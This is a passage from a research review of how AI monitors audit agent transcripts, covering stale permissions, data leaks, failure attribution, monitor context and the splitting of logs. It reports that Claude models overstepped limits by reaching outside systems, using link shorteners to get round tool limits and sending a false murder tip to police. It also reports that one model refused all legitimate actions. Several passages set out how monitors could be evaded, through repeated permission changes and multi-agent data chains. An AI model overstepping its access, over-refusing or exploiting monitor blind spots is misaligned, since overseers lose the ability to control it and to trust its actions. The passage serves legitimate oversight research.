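This is an inference from tests on streams of category words, not a finding about monitors. Chattaraj and Raj warn that their results come from a single artificial task and need checking in each application. Whether the mistake hides a harmful action also depends on how the permission changed. A monitor that relies on an outdated permission misses a breach if the administrator has since withdrawn access, but raises a false alarm if the administrator has since granted it.

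If the inference holds, an agent could exploit it by having its own permission changed many times before misusing that permission. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that understanding interference could help someone write misleading inputs, though they give no example of an agent doing so.

Few other safeguards would catch the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them as circumstances change or for auditing whether an agent had valid permission when it acted.

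Direct tests of withdrawn permissions are more reassuring than the recall tests. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organisation withdraws its manager's authority. The export may still go ahead if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, but must not if the agent's permission came only through the manager. The researchers built pairs of histories in which everyone had the same permissions before the withdrawal, but the right decision afterwards differed.

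GPT-5.6 decided 62 of 64 cases correctly when it had the full history and could write out an analysis. With an automatic extract of at most 256 tokens, it got 32 right, no better than guessing. The extract had dropped the grants that distinguished the two histories in each pair, so the two looked the same. In a related test with full histories, the open model Qwen3.6 got both decisions right in 90 of 96 pairs, and Gemma 4, also an open model, did so in 86. But the pairs were not built to vary how often one permission had changed, so they can't show whether accuracy falls as outdated permissions accumulate.

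*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models as agents rather than as monitors. During each task, the owner withdrew an approval or changed something the approval depended on. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice of the change was in their context, the counts fell to 1 and 0.

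Gemma 4 31B did worse, still taking the unauthorised action in 8 of the 32 runs where the notice arrived before the final step. The model may have given the outdated approval more weight than the notice, or it may have ignored the notice. Each run had only one change, and the notice came close to the action. These conditions resemble the lightest load in the recall tests, where most models made few errors.

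Some models were also too cautious. In a simpler test where models could only commit or abort, GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 legitimate actions. It argued that someone should check the permission again, which the test did not allow. A monitor that behaved this way would miss few withdrawn permissions, but its warnings would be useless for finding them because it would flag legitimate actions too.

Anthropic's classifier also misjudges permissions, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something earlier in the session as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Applying a permission to an action it does not cover resembles a binding error,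 but it could equally be a poor judgement about what the user's words meant. Anthropic does not report whether there were several similar approvals that the classifier could have confused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the classifier now applies to all users on several subscription plans unless they have chosen another setting.

### One customer's data shown to another

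The nearest controlled evidence on monitors comes from *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), which tests whether a monitor catches an assistant showing one customer another customer's data. In each test session, a customer of a shared service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one that belongs either to that customer or to someone else. The monitor reads the session and must approve or block it.

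Xu first works out how well any monitor could do. Suppose a monitor blocks a share b of the leaks and wrongly blocks a share f of the clean sessions. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on leaks and on clean sessions, is

```
(b + (1 − f)) / 2  =  1/2 + (b − f)/2
```

The difference b − f is at most D, the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of session. D is 0 if leaks and clean sessions produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most 1/2 + D/2.

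When the two customers' addresses are equally plausible, D is 0, so even a perfect reasoner can only guess between them at random. Similarly, a monitor that sees only the 14:10 line of the agent log can't tell whether the administrator had withdrawn agent-07's access, because the line would be the same either way.

Xu then made some leaks easy to spot by taking the wrong value from a different field, so that the assistant might give a blood type as a delivery address. D is the share of leaks with such a mismatch. When every leak had a mismatch, a 20-line program that looked up the field's possible values scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

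When Xu also told seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction had no effect when D was 0, as the bound requires. The original prompt had asked only whether the session was "safe to release", and the models may have seen a blood type in place of an address as a harmless mistake. Xu does not explain the remaining 16-point gap.

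Another experiment varied the extra information monitors received. Some saw a second run of the same request, with a different customer's data in the system. If the answer changed, it must have depended on that other customer. Others saw the value the service had stored for the customer who asked. Each version came with or without a rule for comparing the values.

| Extra information | Without a rule | With a rule |
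|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run, and doing so did not help. The bottom row covers six models, fewer than the other two rows. One of those six scored 49% without the rule, even though the correct value was in its context.

Interference is unlikely to explain these misses. Each session was a two-line exchange with at most one other value to compare, and a simple rule scored perfectly when the stored value was available. A monitor that overlooks agent-07's breach may similarly lack the 11:30 line, or an instruction to compare each write with the permission in force. An auditor who saw only the wrong verdict could not tell whether the monitor lacked one of these or confused the 11:30 line with the 09:03 line.

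Xu also let the monitors answer that they could not verify a session, but they did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were the strongest models in the study, so newer ones may well do better. Xu also had to fix an earlier version of the test, which two language models had approved. In 25 of its 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was the larger or later one. Monitors that had the stored value but no rule had partly relied on this pattern, so their score fell from 90% to 68.2% after the fix.

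### Longer sessions

Xu also lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns by adding tool calls and results around the requested value. Monitors that read only one run stayed at chance at every length, because a single run gave them no useful information.

With a second run and the comparison rule, two of seven monitors that had been near-perfect on short sessions were barely above chance on long ones. Those two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven declined smoothly, although no single model did, and the short-session scores did not predict which monitors would fail.

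This sweep varied the length of the session, not the number of similar items in it. Xu generated the added turns independently of whether the session contained a leak, and checked that they contained none of the field's possible values. The value was always at the midpoint, so it was also farther from the end in longer sessions. The result is a good reason to test each monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read, but it doesn't show that interference caused the two failures.

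### When the right record is out of sight

Missing information can also make an agent act on the wrong target. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five.

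A monitor that read one of these transcripts would see only one customer with the right name and a change to that customer's account. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound like Xu's for agents. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent will act without asking equally often in both cases.

When the lookup listed both customers, the agents could see the competing record. With users who could give their street address if asked, the agents changed the wrong account in 4.2% of conversations, averaged over both orders of the two customers, down from 12.9%. They changed the wrong account without questioning it first in only 1.1% of conversations. Confusion between two visible customers can therefore explain only a small part of the original problem, though a list of forty similar customers might be harder.

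A monitor can also have the right evidence and still follow an incomplete record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to review answers that cited internet standards, including some that newer standards had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, but no direct statement that one had replaced the other. In 24 cases, they also saw a line from a faulty record that listed the old standard as still in force.

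| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

With a correct record, all four models caught nearly every outdated citation. When warned that the record might be incomplete, every model except Gemma again caught most of the outdated citations it had been missing, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards still in force.

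Suppose a company gave its monitor a permissions table that still showed agent-07 with write access. The monitor might then clear the 14:10 write even with the 11:30 line in its context. This mistake would look like interference from an outdated permission, but it would happen because the monitor wrongly relied on the table. The effect might be weaker than in Shah and colleagues' test, because the withdrawal is explicit in the 11:30 line.

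Some monitors are designed to read only part of an agent's transcript. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own remarks from what its classifier reads, so that hostile text or clever excuses can't sway it. If only a tool result showed that a permission had been withdrawn, the classifier would not see the withdrawal.

### How to test the inference

An experiment on withdrawn permissions would have to rule out these other explanations. Every transcript would contain all the relevant permission changes, and the researcher would instruct the monitor to compare the write with the latest change. The researcher would vary how many times agent-07's permission had changed, from once to perhaps a hundred. Changes to unrelated settings would fill the remaining lines, so that the transcript's length, the position of the last permission change and the number of questions stayed the same.

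Each transcript would need a second version that differed only in the last change, so that the write was a breach in one and legitimate in the other. As in Choi and colleagues' test, the monitor would get credit only for judging both correctly, so a monitor that approved or blocked everything would score zero.

The twins could also show why a monitor failed. A monitor that relied on outdated permissions would miss breaches after a permission was withdrawn and raise false alarms after a new one was granted, while a monitor that was merely lenient would miss the breaches without raising the false alarms. Spending limits would work better than read and write access, because each limit could be a different amount, so the researcher could trace a wrong answer to the line it came from.

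A second series would keep agent-07's own history short and add permission changes for agents with similar names. This would test whether cross-key intrusions stay rare when the keys look alike.

*GateMem* (2026) offers more natural material for such a test. Its 91 episodes take place in settings such as hospitals and offices and average 13 people and 223 turns, with permissions changing during ordinary conversation. In a medical episode, for example, a relative may learn the time of an appointment but not the lab results. However, *GateMem* tests whether an assistant shares information properly, not whether a monitor detects improper sharing. Its episodes are also short, at roughly 5,000 tokens, and it was not designed to vary the number of permission changes while holding everything else fixed.

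## How well models review agent transcripts

Tests of how well models review transcripts often use failed tasks instead of forbidden actions. A team of agents gets a question wrong, and a model must read the log and name the agent and step responsible. As in an audit, the model must pick one entry out of many and link it to the right agent. It must also understand the task well enough to recognise a mistake, which is harder than comparing agent-07's 14:10 write with the 11:30 line.

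### Which agent, and at which step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test built from 184 logs of failed tasks. Of these, 126 come from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most ten steps each. The other 58 have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with separate jobs, such as browsing the web or reading files.

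The model has to find the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. For agent i acting at step t:

```
D(i, t) = 1  if the task failed, but would have succeeded
             with agent i's action at step t corrected
D(i, t) = 0  otherwise

answer  = the pair (i, t) with D(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

Three experts spent 84 hours in total working out the answers from the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussing them.

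GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways. First, it read the whole log at once. Second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. Third, it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake and kept halving until one step remained. The table shows the percentage of the time it was right without being given the correct answer to the original task.

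| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

On the short logs, all three methods found the right step less often than a random guess would. Step-by-step reading also named the right agent less often than chance on these logs, although Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that every method beat the random baseline. On the long logs, the difference between 8.8% and 3.5% is only about three logs.

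With every method, GPT-4o was better at naming the agent when it was told the correct answer to the task, but its step accuracy improved in only three of the six comparisons. An auditor looking for misconduct would rarely have such an answer.

### Reading everything at once or step by step

The best way to read a log seems to depend on the question. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent most responsible, while reading step by step was usually best for finding the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to how much text the model sees when it decides. It needs the whole log to compare what several agents did, but it can find a single detail more easily in a short piece of text.

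Results under a looser scoring rule fit this explanation. If any answer within five steps of the right one counts as correct, reading everything at once scores 43.1% on the long logs and step-by-step reading scores 33.6%. A model that sees the whole log apparently often picks a step near the mistake instead of the exact one. However, the rule accepts answers across a window of eleven steps, which covers most of the shortest logs in this group.

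The stopping rule could produce much of the same pattern. A step-by-step reader that wrongly objects to a correct step never sees the later ones. Suppose it objects to 5% of correct steps, an invented figure. Its chance of getting as far as step 5 or step 50 is then

```
step 5:   0.95^4  = 0.81
step 50:  0.95^49 = 0.08
```

When the model stops at a step before the actual mistake, it attributes the mistake to the agent that wrote that step. So it would often identify the wrong agent, and would rarely find a late mistake in a long log, even if it judged every step equally well.

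Longer logs can test these explanations, because if small pieces make it easier to find the step, the advantage of reading step by step should grow with the length of the log. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as coding, travel planning and using websites. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in 7.6% of them when it read everything at once and in 5.3% when it read step by step. On a smaller sample of 200 runs, reading everything at once was also slightly better for four of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Step-by-step reading had lost its advantage on these longer logs, as we would expect from the stopping rule.

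Agent accuracy needs a better baseline than random guessing, because some agents fail more often than others. In Magentic-One's logs, WebSurfer, the agent that browses the web, caused the most failures, and all three methods blamed it most often. In *LongRCA Bench*, always blaming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 26.2% of the time when it read everything at once.

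### Newer models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models than GPT-4o on Who&When logs, apparently with the step-by-step method. The newer models did far better.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
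| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in about four of five long logs, but every model in the table missed the exact step in most of them. The ranking is uncertain because the percentages imply only about 28 long logs, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by just one log in identifying the step. These logs may also be easier than the full set of 58. Zheng and colleagues give an average of 29 steps for the long logs, while the counts in *LongRCA Bench* imply an average of about 50 for the full set.

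Zheng and colleagues also tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the same method, the open models found the right step in 0% to 10.7% of the long logs, compared with 25% to 39.3% for the commercial models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not clearly better at this task, which holds among the open models but not when they are compared with the commercial ones.

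They mainly wanted to know whether a model that names the wrong step still has information about the right one. They trained probes, the simple classifiers that Bogdan and Lindsey used to look for character traits, on the open models' activations at the end of each step. The probe scored every step, and the highest-scoring step counted as its answer. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. For all seven models, the probe found the right step more often than any prompting method did.

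Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between what models know and what they report. However, only the probe was trained on logs with the right step marked, which gave it an advantage over the prompted model. It could have learned patterns in the dataset, such as which agents tend to fail and when. A classifier given only the step number and the agent's name would show how much such patterns contribute, but the study does not include one. Zheng and colleagues also tried probes at two places in every layer and do not explain how they chose among them. If they used the test logs to choose, that would have raised the probe's score.

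In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed the models' answers. They looked for attention heads that put most of their attention on the faulty step, and for other heads that most influenced the step number in the answer. They took a vote on the step among up to five heads of the first kind, then added the winning number to the output of the second kind. This raised step accuracy above the best prompting method for every model on both kinds of log. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short logs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the long ones.

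The attention heads that vote were also chosen using marked logs, but they find the step with the mistake through attention the model already gives it. Some wrong answers therefore seem to arise after the model has located the mistake. Ravulapalli and colleagues found the same for some errors in matching nouns to tasks. A wrong verdict from a monitor thus does not prove that the model overlooked the relevant line.

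### What changes as logs get longer

Zhang, Yin and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. All three methods were less accurate on longer logs. Step accuracy fell more sharply than agent accuracy and was close to zero in the longest group.

Random guesses are also less accurate in longer logs. A randomly chosen step is right about 9% of the time in a log of 11 steps and 0.9% in a log of 110. GPT-4o was not far above chance to begin with, so part of the decline would have occurred even if it had read the long logs as well as the short ones.

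*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) divided the same 58 logs into six groups by length, from 5 to 16 steps in the shortest group to 113 to 130 in the longest. Its method, which traces how an error passes from one step to the next, kept relatively high step accuracy in all six groups. Agent accuracy dropped on some of the longer logs, both for this method and for an earlier one, CHIEF. This is almost the reverse of the first study, in which step accuracy fell most.

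Neither pattern is well established. Liao and colleagues' groups have only 9 to 11 logs each, so one log changes a group's accuracy by about ten percentage points. They also ran CHIEF on Claude Opus 4.6, while their own method used GPT-4o by default, so differences between the two methods could come from the models.

*LongRCA Bench* has 1,140 runs, so it can compare accuracy across run lengths more reliably. All six methods did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not keep falling after that. The best method's step accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn against attributing any of these differences to length, because the groups contain different mixes of tasks.

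Depending on the type of task and the review method, a model can do better on longer runs. The coding runs from one source, SWE-bench Pro, averaged 287 steps, far more than the runs as a whole. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each of these runs all at once, it found the right step in only 1.6% of them, its worst result for any source. With the best method, which first picks out candidate steps, it found the right step in 38.3%, its best result for any source.

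Longer logs also tend to contain subtler mistakes. In one travel-planning run, an agent mistook nightly hotel prices for two-night totals. Later checks corrected an unrelated error in the budget but kept the wrong hotel total, so the plan failed because of a mistake made many steps earlier. People find such cases hard too, and two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and discarded 60 unclear runs, but some answers counted as model errors may still be defensible readings of the log.

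Longer runs have more steps to choose from, more varied actions and a greater distance between a mistake and its consequences. They also usually involve more agents, though this matters less for Magentic-One, where the same team of five produced every log. Who&When and *LongRCA Bench* therefore cannot show how much of the lost accuracy comes from length alone.

These tests are even less informative about interference. Neither varies the number of similar agents, files or accounts while keeping transcript length fixed. Their agents also have distinct jobs, and names such as WebSurfer and FileSurfer are easier to tell apart than agent-05 and agent-07. A model that blames the wrong agent may have kept track of what each one did but misjudged which made the mistake.

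### How soon a monitor raises the alarm

A monitor meant to stop an agent has to notice a harmful action while the agent is still running. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can do this, using 9,429 artificial transcripts of coding agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the transcripts from descriptions of 127 kinds of incident. In a rogue run, the agent works normally at first and then does something it has no permission to do, such as copying passwords to an outside server. The monitor sees one new step at a time and may raise an alarm at any point.

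Their main measure is the *early-intervention rate*:

```
rate = rogue runs with the first alarm 0 to 3 steps after the first rogue step
       / all rogue runs with an alarm
```

An alarm before the first rogue step counts as a failure, since the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The score leaves out rogue runs without any alarm, so a monitor can score well while missing most rogue runs.

GPT-4.1-mini, the monitor in the main experiments, had an early-intervention rate of 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 on runs of 9 to 14 and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. A monitor guessing at random would also do worse on longer runs, so the decline does not by itself show that GPT-4.1-mini loses track as the transcript grows. The last column below, which is not from *StepShield*, shows the rate for a monitor that raises its alarm at a random step in every run, assuming that all run lengths and all starting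 points for the rogue behaviour are equally likely.

| Steps in the run | GPT-4.1-mini | Random alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3–8 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 9–14 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 15–20 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

GPT-4.1-mini beats random alarms by more on the longest runs than on the shortest. In a short run, almost any alarm falls near the rogue step, while in a long run, an alarm can more easily be too early or too late. The decline is therefore poor evidence that the model read the longer transcripts less well. Even a convincing decline would show only an effect of length, like the one in Xu's longer sessions.

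Felicia and colleagues also varied how many earlier steps the monitor could see. The rate was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.56 with three earlier steps, 0.59 with five and 0.55 with all of them. They conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal.

A difference of 0.04 is too small to support that conclusion by itself. The monitor raised an alarm in roughly 390 of the 639 rogue runs, which gives each rate a margin of error of about 0.05. The two versions are also identical for the first six steps of every run, because there are at most five earlier steps to show the monitor. The runs have at most 20 steps, so we can't tell from this result whether a monitor should see all of a transcript with thousands of steps.

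Another problem is that GPT-4.1-mini did much better on a separate set of 216 runs, built from new incident descriptions, than on the larger set Felicia and colleagues used to study length and earlier steps. It caught 95% of the rogue runs in the separate set and 62% in the larger one, with early-intervention rates of 0.89 and 0.59. It raised false alarms on 5.6% of the clean runs in the separate set and 36.4% in the larger one. Felicia and colleagues explain that the larger set's clean runs were unusually hard for this monitor, which could account for the false alarms but not for the many additional rogue runs it missed.

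On the separate set, whether alarms came in time also depended on the kind of misconduct. All alarms came in time for destructive actions, hijacked computing resources and malicious software packages, compared with 78% for stolen data and 72% for agents that gave themselves extra permissions. Each kind had only about 18 rogue runs, so this order is tentative. It fits the distinction between actions that look harmful in themselves, such as wiping a database, and actions whose harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. However, each run has a single agent, so the monitor could not have confused two agents.

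### Incidents that came to light late

Developers already use models to search their own transcripts, on a far larger scale than in any of these tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth incident.

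The scan relied on an AI agent's search for tests that might have had internet access, and this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The scan missed this incident because the search had left out those transcripts, not because a model had misread them.

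Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to measure how often a scan misses one. A scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. False alarms also matter at this scale. If Claude wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have about 9,200 false reports to check.

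Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In another case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

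According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages on July 18. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip through a Philadelphia police form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

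Anthropic published its report 83 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the criticism covered both detecting and reporting the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from each.

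The model's instructions may have made the action harder to recognise as a violation. The prohibitions listed in Bot Mutiny included logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms in general. A monitor that checked each action against this list could have matched every action to the right rule and still approved the tip. To flag the tip, it would have had to recognise the harm a false murder tip could do, or notice that the page contained no description to match.

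Anthropic was already running other monitors by then. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes automated checks of transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models. The checks looked for models that had broken out of their test environment and for mistakes in how staff had set it up. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, had already been released, and filling in a form on a page it had been sent to was not a breakout. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

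## What reduces the confusion, and at what cost

The cheapest remedies change only what an auditor asks. In Wang and Sun's tests, telling a model to ignore earlier entries barely helped, but asking about fewer keys at once helped a great deal. Naming exactly what to check also helped a great deal in Xu's tests. Other remedies change what the model reads or how it works, and these either cost more money or hide some evidence from the monitor. Two studies tested such remedies on monitors. One showed a judge less of the transcript, and the other regrouped the transcript by task. The rest of the evidence comes from tests of recall, question answering, counting and coding.

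### Searching first, then answering

If accuracy falls as competing passages multiply, using a search to select the relevant ones for the model to read could help. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with 100 questions, each of which needed two supporting paragraphs. They mixed those two with other paragraphs to make texts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. The model read either the whole text or only the paragraphs that best matched the question in a keyword search, kept in their original order.

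| Text length in tokens | Paragraphs kept | Both supporting paragraphs kept | Correct with everything | Correct after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16 of 29 | 94% | 66% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 16 of 232 | 92% | 65% | 65% |
| 128,000 | 16 of 930 | 86% | 59% | 64% |
| 256,000 | 16 of 1,857 | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| 512,000 | 16 of 3,711 | 79% | 57% | 59% |
| 512,000 | 192 of 3,711 | 93% | 57% | 64% |

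Up to 32,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 lost almost no accuracy by reading the full text, so the search had little room to help. At 512,000 tokens, keeping only 16 paragraphs gained two correct answers overall. On the 79 questions where the search kept both supporting paragraphs, the model got 56 right after the search and 47 with the full text, a gain of nine. On the other 21, it got 3 right after the search and 10 with the full text, a loss of seven.

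When the search kept 192 paragraphs instead of 16, the model still gained nine questions but lost only two. The prompt was about 25,000 tokens long, a twentieth of the original. The net gain of seven questions could be chance, since a difference that large would arise about 9% of the time if the search had no effect. The search also shortened the prompt and removed competitors at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

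In theory, removing competitors raises the ceiling on accuracy, but the formula assumes that the remaining competitors are a random sample. A search keeps the passages that most resemble the question, which are likely to be the strongest competitors. If the strongest competitor is always kept, the ceiling doesn't change, because the proof depends only on that competitor.

A search of the agent log for "agent-07" and "/payroll" would have this problem. It would drop agent-05's line but keep the cancelled permission from 09:03. If it kept too few lines, it might also drop the 11:30 withdrawal and leave the monitor with only the cancelled permission. The automatic extracts in Choi and colleagues' test failed in a similar way.

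An auditor also can't search for a breach without knowing what it looks like. *Back to Basics* (2026) builds on a monitor in which one model reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious steps, and a second model judges only those steps. However, the first model still has every competitor in its context.

### Showing the judge less of the transcript

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, measured how much of a transcript a monitor needs. Their monitors, which they call judges, check AI agents that look for security flaws in computer systems. The judge sees each command before it runs and allows or rejects it. A client might allow an agent to test one server but not another, so the same command can be legitimate or a violation depending on its target.

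The test has 4,897 commands and other tool calls from 100 transcripts. Five professional security testers labelled each call, and a majority judged 7.7% of the calls to be out of bounds. Eight models then judged every call with five different amounts of context. The table shows the share of violations that each of four models caught, and the cost per 1,000 calls for two of those models.

| What the judge saw besides the call | GLM-5.2 | Cost | Claude Opus 4.8 | Cost | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
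|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0% | $0.79 | 2% | $6.79 | 1% | 25% |
| Rules and the user's request | 79% | $1.38 | 94% | $4.20 | 81% | 87% |
| The same, plus earlier calls | 87% | $3.22 | 86% | $9.76 | 43% | 76% |
| The same, plus summaries of results | 86% | $4.81 | 86% | $16.56 | 40% | 69% |
| The full transcript | 86% | $6.01 | 84% | $17.64 | 44% | 63% |

General rules alone were almost useless, because the limits for each task were in the user's request. Adding the request made the largest difference. Context beyond the request helped GLM-5.2, an open model, but made the other three models miss more violations.

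Giving Claude Opus 4.8 the full transcript, instead of only the rules and the request, mostly traded false alarms for missed violations. False alarms fell from about 565 to about 365, while missed violations rose from about 22 to about 60. Sonnet 4.6 also became more lenient. GPT-5.4-mini got worse, catching fewer violations while the share of its alarms that were justified fell from 35% to 26%.

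Earlier calls resemble the one under review, so interference could have contributed to these losses. But a longer history also makes the context longer, and a long run of accepted calls might make the next one look normal. Caldwell and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, and they ran each combination only once.

They recommend giving GLM-5.2 the request and earlier calls when cost matters, and giving Claude Opus 4.8 only the request when a missed violation would be very serious. Even the best combination had an F1 score of 0.66, while human experts averaged 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the others.

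The short version works because the user states the limits at the start, but in the agent log an administrator changes them at 11:30. A judge that saw only the morning's permissions and the 14:10 write would miss that change and approve the write, even if it read both carefully.

### Splitting the log by agent

An auditor could give a monitor one agent's log lines at a time. For agent-07, the monitor would see only the three lines from 09:03, 11:30 and 14:10, so it could no longer confuse agent-07 with agent-05. But those lines would still include the outdated permission, which the recall tests suggest is the greater danger.

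Splitting also hides actions that involve several agents. Suppose the company lets its agents message one another, and the log continues:

```
15:02  agent-06  read   /payroll/march.csv
15:04  agent-06  sent   contents of march.csv to agent-10
15:07  agent-10  wrote  /reports/summary.csv
15:20  agent-11  read   /reports/summary.csv
```

If the summary contains the salaries, they have reached agent-11, which has no access to the payroll folder. Agent-06 is allowed to read that folder, agent-10 is allowed to write reports, and agent-11 is allowed to read them. A monitor that checks each agent's actions separately finds only permitted reads and writes, plus one message. It might flag the message, but it can't trace where the data went.

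Other ways of splitting separate other related events. Splitting by folder separates the payroll read from the report that followed, and splitting the day at noon separates the 11:30 withdrawal from the 14:10 write.

The auditor could instead check every group of three agents. With twelve agents there are 220 such groups, and each agent belongs to 55 of them, so a monitor would read every line 55 times. It would also have 220 chances to raise a false alarm, and it could still miss a chain of four agents. Checking each agent separately and then following only the files and messages that pass between agents might require less reading, but this depends on the log recording every transfer.

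Even a single agent's transcript has to be cut with care. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a system that cuts transcripts only at safe points, such as after a tool has returned its result, and carries forward a memory of earlier parts. Felicia and colleagues' monitor did about as well with five earlier steps as with all of them, though only on short runs with one agent.

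### Regrouping without removing anything

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between splitting a transcript and showing it in its original order. A program groups the steps of a coding agent's transcript by task, using fixed rules rather than calls to a language model, and keeps each step's text and original position.

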